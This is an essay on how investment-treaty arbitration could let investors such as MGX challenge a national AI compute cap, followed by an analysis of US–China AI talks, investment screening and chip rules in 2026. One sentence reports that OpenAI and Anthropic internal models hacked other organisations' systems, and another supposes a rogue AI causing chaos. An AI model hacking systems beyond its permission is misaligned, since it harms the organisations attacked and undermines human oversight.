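Under most treaties, only a government can complain when another government breaks its promises. Investment treaties usually let the investor bring the claim, in a process called investor-state dispute settlement. The investor notifies the government and tries to negotiate, often for six months. If that fails, the dispute goes to a tribunal, usually of three arbitrators. Each side picks one, and the third acts as chair. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. Tribunals generally award money and leave the law in place. Courts in ICSID's member countries enforce its awards much like their own judgments (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, 2026).

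A government commits *indirect expropriation* when it leaves investors as the legal owners of their property but destroys most of its value or use. Tribunals usually require a "substantial deprivation", so a rule that only cuts profits does not qualify. *Fair and equitable treatment* is a broader promise, found in almost 95% of treaties according to Lightfoot and colleagues. It forbids arbitrary or discriminatory decisions and unfair procedures. It can also protect an investor who relied on a government's assurances, even if the investment keeps most of its value.

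A state's main defence is the *police powers* doctrine. Under this doctrine, a state generally owes no compensation for a proportionate rule that protects the public, if it acts in good faith and does not discriminate.

### Claims over tobacco, nuclear power and oil

In 2010 the tobacco company Philip Morris used a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay to challenge two Uruguayan rules. One allowed only a single variety of each cigarette brand, so the company had to withdraw seven of its 13 products. The other required health warnings to cover 80% of each packet. Philip Morris wanted Uruguay to repeal the rules and pay about $25 million, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2016). The tribunal rejected every claim in 2016 and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

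The arbitrators unanimously found that Uruguay had not expropriated anything, according to IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018). Philip Morris could still sell cigarettes there, and the rules were a valid use of police powers, even though the treaty did not mention such powers. Uruguay did not have to prove that its rules had improved health, only that they were a reasonable attempt to do so. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention helped show that they were. One arbitrator dissented on fair treatment because he thought the single-variety rule was arbitrary, and he noted that the convention did not require it.

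A compute cap based on an international agreement would probably be easier to defend than one a government devised alone. But IISD doubts that tribunals would defer as much to governments where the science is less settled. Experts disagree far more about the danger of advanced AI than about the danger of smoking.

Philip Morris also challenged Australia's plain packaging law, seeking at least $4.2 billion, according to Packaging News' *Plain packaging stoush comes to a bitter end*. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 without ruling on the law itself. It found that the company had moved ownership of its Australian business to Hong Kong mainly to gain treaty protection, when it could already foresee the dispute. Australia still spent almost A$24 million on lawyers and arbitration and recovered only half, according to Sydney Business Insights' *A half-burnt cigarette*. An AI investor could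 hold its stake through a country with a useful treaty, but it would have to arrange this before a dispute was foreseeable.

Germany paid a foreign investor after deciding in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations. Only months earlier, it had agreed to let them run longer. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company with shares in two of the plants, claimed €4.7 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects foreign investment in energy. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four companies a total of €2.4 billion, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, about 30% of its claim, and the phase-out continued.

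Germany also had a domestic legal reason to pay. Its constitutional court had ruled that the phase-out was legal but that the companies deserved some compensation, and the German companies RWE, EnBW and E.ON received money too. Vattenfall's treaty claim may have increased its share, but the tribunal never ruled on it.

Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a claim against Italy under the Energy Charter Treaty after Italy restricted offshore drilling and refused to let it produce oil from the Ombrina Mare field. In 2022 a tribunal awarded the company €190 million plus interest. Climate Case Chart's *Rockhopper v. Italy* records that the company had asked for its expected profits as well as the money it had spent. An ICSID committee annulled the award in June 2025 because one of the arbitrators had failed to make a disclosure.

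Rockhopper was due €31 million from an insurance policy against annulment and continued the dispute with a new claim, which went to a new tribunal in April 2026, according to IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* (2026). Italy had left the treaty before Rockhopper first sued, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves.

### Whether the risk of claims deters regulation

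Critics fear *regulatory chill*, in which governments weaken, delay or abandon good rules because they might have to compensate investors. *Investor-state disputes threaten the global green energy transition* (2022), by Kyla Tienhaara and colleagues, estimates that claims over oil and gas projects cancelled under climate policy could reach $340 billion. Boston University's *How Treaty-protected Fossil Fuel Projects Could Delay Climate Action* compares this with the $321 billion of public climate finance worldwide in fiscal year 2020.

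The $340 billion is an estimate of what investors might claim, not what they would win. Fossil-fuel companies have still won enough in investor-state cases to worry a finance ministry, with awards of at least $82.8 billion so far, according to CFR's *Trade Tools for Climate Action*.

A government rarely admits that it dropped a rule to avoid a lawsuit, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2023), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, found that governments had abandoned nearly 24% of the regulations that private investors disputed. Some of these may have been unfair rules that deserved to go. But the figure leaves out rules that officials never proposed because they feared a claim.

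*The Impact of Foreign Investors' Challenges to Domestic Regulations* found that share prices in an industry rose after a foreign investor challenged a rule affecting that industry. Prices also rose for domestic companies that could not easily bring such a claim themselves, so shareholders probably expected weaker regulation rather than compensation. The effect was mainly in developed countries, where most frontier labs are.

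Berge and Berger (2019), in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, note that most of the evidence on regulatory chill consists of anecdotes and case studies. PoliSciData's *Investment Disputes Hit Anti-Smoking Rules* summarises research that found disputes significantly delayed two kinds of anti-smoking rule but had a smaller overall effect than critics had assumed. New Zealand, for example, waited for the result of Australia's case before introducing plain packaging.

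Claims therefore seem more likely to delay or weaken a safety rule than to prevent it. A delay could matter more for AI than for tobacco, because labs release new frontier models every few months and Australia's case took four years to reach a ruling.

### A compute cap and the campus near Paris

The planned AI campus at Fouju, near Paris, shows how a claim over a compute cap might work. MGX is developing it with Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026) puts the site's eventual capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and the partners plan a second site. The grid operator RTE (2026) has agreed to supply the first 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and a second stage of 700 megawatts before the end of 2029.

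Suppose that in early 2028 France joins a safety agreement that caps the compute anyone may use to train a single model. The campus may still train smaller models and run finished ones, but it can no longer rent out its machines for the largest training runs.

MGX is the only partner with an obvious treaty claim. Mistral and Bpifrance are French, so they would have to use French courts, and the United States has no investment treaty with France that would let Nvidia go to arbitration. France and the UAE signed one in 1991. The *Agreement concerning the reciprocal promotion and protection of investments* (United Nations, 1996) covers minority and indirect shareholdings. It also covers investments by either government, and an attached protocol defines the UAE's government to include its local authorities, so Abu Dhabi could qualify as an investor, as well as MGX.

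A country can end the treaty by giving a year's notice, but the treaty then protects existing investments for another 20 years. If France gave notice on the day it joined the safety agreement, the treaty would protect MGX's stake until about 2049.

If talks failed for six months, MGX could take its claim to ICSID. France might object that ICSID hears claims by private investors and companies against states, while MGX acts for a government. State-owned companies can usually use ICSID when they act commercially, but MGX's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. Winning this objection would not help France much because, under the treaty, disputes that ICSID cannot hear go to a separate tribunal.

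#### The claim and the defences

MGX would probably struggle to prove indirect expropriation. Suppose the cap reduces the value of the finished campus from €12 billion to €8 billion. The campus has lost a third of its value but is still a useful data centre, much as Philip Morris still had a business in Uruguay. MGX would have a stronger case if hardly anyone wanted to rent the machines for other work.

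The treaty's promise of "just and equitable treatment" would be more useful to MGX. MGX could argue that France had courted its investment and then changed the rules. President Macron attended the announcement of the expansion, and a French public bank is a partner. But general encouragement is weaker grounds for a claim than a specific promise. The EU had also adopted its AI Act, which uses a compute threshold, before the partners formed the joint venture in May 2025. France could argue that MGX should have expected stricter rules, as the Uruguay tribunal said of tobacco companies.

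MGX would find it hard to prove discrimination as long as the cap also applied to Mistral and other French labs. Its case would be much stronger if France exempted a national laboratory or gave French companies a larger allowance. Lightfoot and colleagues likewise expect claims to fail when a state has a legitimate reason to restrict a dangerous technology, but see clear scope for a claim when the state favours domestic competitors.

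How France wrote the rule would also matter. The treaty's protocol lists restrictions on buying or transporting "means of production and operation of any kind" as impediments to fair treatment, and AI chips could easily fit that description. A limit on buying chips might therefore be riskier for France than a limit on how the campus uses them, even though chip purchases would be easier for inspectors to count.

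France would have trouble relying on national security, because the treaty has no exception for it. International law excuses a breach in cases of necessity, but only if the state faces a grave and imminent danger and has no other way to avert it. A cap meant to prevent a future disaster might not qualify.

Even when a treaty protects security interests, tribunals may disagree about what that protection means. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* describes two cases over India's cancellation of the same satellite contract. One tribunal rejected India's security defence, while the other reduced the damages because it thought security concerns accounted for 60% of the decision to cancel.

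France would probably win if the cap was gradual, applied equally to everyone and had broad scientific support. But it would have to spend millions defending the case and could not be sure of winning.

#### How much the stake is worth

If MGX won, the two sides would still argue about the amount. If MGX owned 30% of the site (an invented figure), it would claim 30% of the €4 billion loss on the finished campus, or €1.2 billion. France would reply that only about a sixth of the campus had power when the cap took effect, and that profits from buildings that did not yet exist were speculative. On that basis, MGX would have lost about €200 million. The tribunal might instead disregard profit forecasts and base compensation on what MGX had spent.

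Compensation for expropriation depends on the investment's "real value" in a "normal economic situation" before any threat to take it. MGX would want the investment valued at a date before anyone had proposed the cap. France could argue that AI prices in a boom don't reflect a normal economic situation. The treaty provides no formula for compensating a breach of just and equitable treatment, so the arbitrators would have a lot of discretion.

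A cap could also change the campus's income in ways that are hard to predict. If labs could no longer train larger models, they might spend more on running the ones they had, which could increase demand for the campus.

### Claims against the United States

The United States has no investment treaty with the UAE, so MGX would have to rely on American courts for claims over its shares in American labs, unless it held those shares through another country. Singapore and South Korea have trade agreements with the United States that allow investor claims, so Anthropic's shareholders from those countries might be able to challenge an American limit on AI. But both agreements let a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security, which makes the United States much harder to sue than France.

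Inspections, like caps, could lead to compensation claims. Some recent trade agreements bar governments from demanding a foreign company's technology as a condition of doing business. Lightfoot and colleagues suggest that a rule requiring a foreign AI company to give regulators access to its models might violate such a clause. If so, even a safety audit that cost investors very little could be challenged before a tribunal.

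### What a safety agreement could say about claims

Governments have already excluded some health rules from investor claims. After the Philip Morris case, Australia and Hong Kong signed a new investment agreement that excludes tobacco regulation. A Pacific trade agreement, the TPP-11, also prevents tobacco companies from suing Australia over its tobacco laws, according to SEATCA's *Revealed*. A safety agreement could include a similar *carve-out* that bars investor claims over compute limits, audits or pauses required by the agreement.

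A carve-out offers more protection than an ordinary exception, which a government has to argue before the arbitrators. Tribunals have generally read exceptions narrowly. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* (2023) finds that the exceptions in existing treaties are too narrow for the concerns that AI raises, and proposes treaty changes.

Another option is a priority clause, under which the safety agreement prevails if it conflicts with an investment treaty. The 1992 North American Free Trade Agreement did this for the trade obligations in several environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol. Such a clause may be easier to negotiate than a detailed carve-out, but investors could still argue that no conflict exists. For example, France could comply with a compute cap and still compensate MGX, so a tribunal might require it to do both.

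Neither clause would bind a country that stayed outside the agreement. If France and the United States signed but the UAE did not, the agreement could not remove the rights that France promised the UAE in their 1991 treaty. France would have to persuade the UAE to amend the treaty, or ask MGX to waive compensation claims in return for permission to expand the campus. Other governments therefore have a reason to bring the Gulf states into a safety agreement early, even though those states have no leading frontier lab.

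Tienhaara, Thrasher and Gallagher (2025) go further in *Ending the Era of Investor-State Dispute Settlement* and argue for abolishing investor claims because they restrict governments' freedom to regulate. CSIS's *Investor-State Dispute Settlement* defends such claims, noting that renewable-energy investors also brought them after Spain withdrew promised subsidies.

Abolishing investor claims would also hinder Bostrom's plan for worldwide shareholding, which relies partly on treaties against nationalisation. A carve-out could preserve that protection if it covered only safety limits that apply equally to domestic and foreign owners. France would then owe no compensation for stopping MGX's campus from training a dangerous model, but would still have to pay if it seized the campus.

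## The United States and China: agreements without shared ownership

The United States and China have no bilateral investment treaty, and investors in each country now own very little of the other's AI industry. The two governments still made several agreements on AI in 2026, so cooperation on AI does not require substantial cross-investment.

The financial ties used to be larger. In "U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies" (2023), Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University counted 401 deals between 2015 and 2021 in which American investors put money into Chinese AI companies, about 17% of all investments in those companies. Both governments have since blocked most of this investment.

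### How Washington restricts investment

President Biden ordered the first American limits on investment in Chinese technology in August 2023. The Treasury Department's outbound investment rule, which carries out that order, took effect in January 2025 and covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains that the rule bans some investments and requires Americans to notify the Treasury of others. Officials do not review each deal, so investors have to work out for themselves which category applies.

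For AI, the category depends partly on training compute. The rule bans investment in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also bans investment in AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. If a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and no ban applies, the investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. Proposals for a safety treaty use similar thresholds, but this rule restricts who may fund a Chinese model and does not limit how powerful the model may be.

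The Treasury says it is concerned that investors bring not only money but also "intangible benefits", such as management advice and contacts, which could help China's armed forces and intelligence services. Someone who buys a few shares on a stock exchange brings few of these benefits, and the rule exempts publicly traded securities. Americans can therefore still buy shares in a listed Chinese lab such as MiniMax.

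On December 18, 2025, President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which puts the programme into law for seven years. It adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the list of countries, and hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the list of technologies. The existing rule stays in force until the Treasury issues new regulations, which it must do by March 13, 2027. In *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues expect little effect on investment flows.

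The Act could matter more in negotiations. A president could have cancelled Biden's order without Congress, but would now probably need its agreement to end the programme as part of a deal with China. The president can still exempt particular activities in the national interest.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, screens foreign investment in American companies, including Chinese investment, for security risks. A 2018 law lets it review even minority stakes in companies that have critical technology or sensitive personal data. In February 2025 Trump told officials to use CFIUS to keep investors linked to China out of American technology, arguing that Beijing uses such investments to acquire the technology.

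### How Beijing restricts investment

China's most prominent decision was to block Meta's purchase of Manus, a company with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent for tasks such as programming and market research. Manus closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. On April 27, 2026, China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, banned the purchase and told the companies to undo it, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). Meta said it had complied with the law.

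The commission gave no reason beyond "laws and regulations". Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, gives a Beijing lawyer's view of the likely motives. Manus had developed much of its technology in China, and officials probably did not want its software, data and engineers to strengthen an American rival. They may also have seen the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese rules. Zhou thinks this was the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover of an AI company under China's 2021 investment-screening measures.

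Beijing was also restricting smaller investments. According to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026), officials had told several private technology companies, including Moonshot AI, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. The report relies on unnamed sources and describes the guidance as part of Beijing's response to the Manus deal.

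The US government worries that American money and advice will strengthen China's armed forces, while the Chinese government worries that American buyers will take away China's technology and talent. Both would have to change their policies before Bostrom's plan for worldwide shareholding could link their labs through shared ownership.

### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This simple statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president.

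Interest revived in the spring of 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model, alarmed both governments. Their officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May, and after the summit the two countries agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. Fudan University quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion" in Beijing.

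In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations' systems. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the American and Chinese governments to respond by discussing how to slow AI development. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side, rejected a pause because he thought China would not join one. Later that month, economic officials from both countries met in New York and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

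Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and an incident channel during Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. Neither passage defines an incident or requires a government to report one.

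On November 11 Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a second point of agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that neither country should let AI start a major military operation by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

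China's official account does not mention either agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. This general appeal is compatible with what Trump and Bessent described, but it is not a promise. There seems to be no joint text, so the Shenzhen agreements are known mainly from American officials' descriptions of a private conversation.

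### Chips, tariffs and rare earths

Washington tightened its chip controls with a new rule that took effect on November 19, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that American export rules use for chips. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier lab uses. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

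The US government says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the chip controls by renting machines abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it (BIS, 2026). Bessent's department was therefore negotiating with China over AI risks while drafting new limits on China's access to AI chips.

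The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Two Singaporean state investors had put money into Anthropic six months earlier, but that was evidently not enough for Washington to exempt Singapore.

China can still buy the H200 under licence, but Bessent said it had ordered few because it wanted to develop its own chips. This preference for Chinese chips weakens Washington's bargaining position.

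China's own leverage comes largely from rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. China controls roughly 70% of the world's supply and restricted exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs. The two countries then agreed to a one-year trade truce. At the September summit they extended it by two months and promised to keep working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said that rare-earth shipments still needed to return to "appropriate levels". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open.

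### Whether a shared fear of accidents is enough

The simplest explanation for the talks is that both governments fear what AI might do. The Center for American Progress argues that the talks require self-interest rather than trust. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, even if an American lab had built it. Beijing therefore has a reason to want Washington to warn it about such an AI, whether or not Chinese investors own any of the lab.

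The timing fits this explanation. The alarm over Mythos came shortly before the May summit, and the hacking incidents came two months before the September agreement. Cross-border ownership was shrinking throughout this period, so it cannot explain why cooperation increased.

The Cold War also shows that rivals can cooperate without owning each other's industries. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when they had almost no investments in each other. In 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty.

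That treaty is stronger evidence than any agreement on AI between the United States and China, because it imposed verified limits. But it was easier to accept than a cap on training compute would be. Both signatories kept enough other nuclear weapons to destroy each other, and the missiles earned them no money. A government that limited its frontier labs might give up economic growth as well as a possible military lead.

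Fear can also push a government to race harder. In the interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent said American labs had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that thinks this way will welcome warnings about accidents but resist limits on its own labs.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, accepts this and proposes a modest form of cooperation called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, and the two would share some information about threats and testing methods. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which a country might want even an adversary to use. In regular talks, each side would also learn whether the other had thought seriously about a danger. This might reduce racing, because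 governments that know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume the worst. But Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably not possible at the moment.

### Whether trade did the work

Another explanation is that the two countries cooperated on AI because a complete break in trade would have done too much damage to both economies. They traded about $580 billion of goods in 2024, far more than American investors ever put into Chinese AI. American manufacturers need rare earths from China, whose factories need American customers.

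The way the governments organised the talks supports this view. The Treasury secretary, not a scientist or a general, spoke for the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchange as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. The leaders then announced the incident channel in the same package as the longer truce and a Chinese promise to buy American coal.

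But the two countries had traded heavily for decades without making an agreement on AI, so trade alone can't explain why they made one in 2026. The Lima statement came while Biden was tightening chip controls, and Trump's new chip rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting. Disputes over technology and trade do not seem to rule out cooperation on AI risks.

The two explanations are fairly compatible. Trade gave Trump and Xi reasons to meet three times in a year, and fear of AI put it on the agenda. If the truce, which is due to expire in January 2027, collapses and the incident channel keeps working, that would suggest that fear is enough to sustain the channel. If China closes the channel in response to new tariffs, trade will look more important. If Copeland is right that expectations matter more than current trade, a truce extended by only two months is a weak foundation.

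Making AI safety part of a trade bargain would also carry risks. Sheehan argues that Washington should refuse to loosen chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures, because a country that adopts such measures only as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly. This is a good objection to trading chips for safety research or testing, which officials could easily do badly on purpose. It is less convincing for a compute cap that inspectors could verify, since even a reluctant government would have to comply or risk being caught.

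### Whether the commitments are too weak to count

A sceptic could reply that there is little cooperation to explain. Trump did not define the guardrails, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military pledge will work. The pledge might require a person to approve each strike, or only the overall operation, with AI then choosing the targets. On the day he met Xi, Trump also told other leaders that he opposed strong regulation of AI.

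The incident channel is more concrete, but earlier channels have often failed when the two countries needed them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. An article in China-US Focus called an AI hotline "of questionable value" because of such problems.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, is more hopeful. Its model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from both countries discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren think a dialogue can last if it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and is useful to both sides. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until April 2024. China could close an AI channel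 in the same way during a Taiwan crisis, when a misunderstood cyberattack would be most dangerous.

The 2026 agreements are therefore good evidence that two countries can begin to cooperate on AI without mutual financial stakes. They are much weaker evidence about stricter agreements, such as a cap on compute, which would cost investors far more. Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed such a cap to the other.

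### Whether rules are easier before commercial ties grow

The lack of commercial ties might even be an advantage. Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, argues this in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), drawing on the political scientist William Norris's work on *economic statecraft*, the use of economic tools for foreign policy. Norris emphasises that governments do not trade with each other directly, so they have to influence companies, which have their own interests.

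In this framework, economic pressure works when the country applying it needs the trade less than its target does, the target cannot find a substitute, and the demand is small enough for the target to accept. Andrade argues that the American trade war with China met none of these conditions. Between 2017 and 2024, China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising as companies moved their orders to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. Tens of thousands of exporters found ways around the policy.

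By contrast, perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier of AI, and they have few subsidiaries or joint ventures in the other country. Officials could bring all the lab heads together. Andrade suggests agreeing on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, before companies build a network that governments cannot control. Chinese labs are already selling access to their models in South-East Asia and the Middle East, and anyone can copy an open model after its release.

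This argument reverses the case for mutual stakes, since more investment would give more companies a reason to resist the rules. Nvidia's lobbying over its Chinese sales supports this argument. However, Andrade combines two advantages that can exist separately. Having only a few labs makes rules easier to enforce, but those few labs could still own shares in each other. Norris's conditions also concern pressure on an unwilling country, so they do not show when two governments will cooperate voluntarily.

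There may also be less time to reach an agreement than Andrade suggests. American labs have few Chinese shareholders, but they already have many others with a reason to oppose limits. An agreement on tests would threaten these shareholders less than a cap on compute would, so it has a better chance of being reached before opposition grows.

### Whether Gulf investors could act as go-betweens

State-backed Gulf investors with shares in both American and Chinese labs might offer to carry messages, host talks or hold a deposit that a government would lose if it broke an agreement.

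Algeria did something similar for the United States and Iran in 1981. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Iran got access to the money only after Algeria confirmed that 52 American hostages had left the country, so neither government had to trust the other to act first. Algeria could do this because both sides trusted it, not because it owned shares in their companies.

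There is no public sign that a Gulf fund has acted as a go-between on AI. American and Chinese officials negotiated directly in 2026. The UAE has helped mediate prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine, but governments and diplomats did that work, not investment funds.

American policy also makes it harder for these investors to stay neutral. The UAE has agreed to cut its AI ties with China, and the November rule restricts how much computing power its data centres can rent to Chinese companies. The outbound investment rule generally stops Americans from investing in a foreign fund they know will probably make investments in China that the rule bans. A Gulf fund that wants American partners therefore has a reason to avoid Chinese labs.

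The investors' own interests are also a problem. Gulf funds might be useful in negotiations over an incident channel or access to chips, but China and the United States would have reason to doubt the funds' advice on a limit that would make their shares less valuable. Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could still host the talks without owning any shares.
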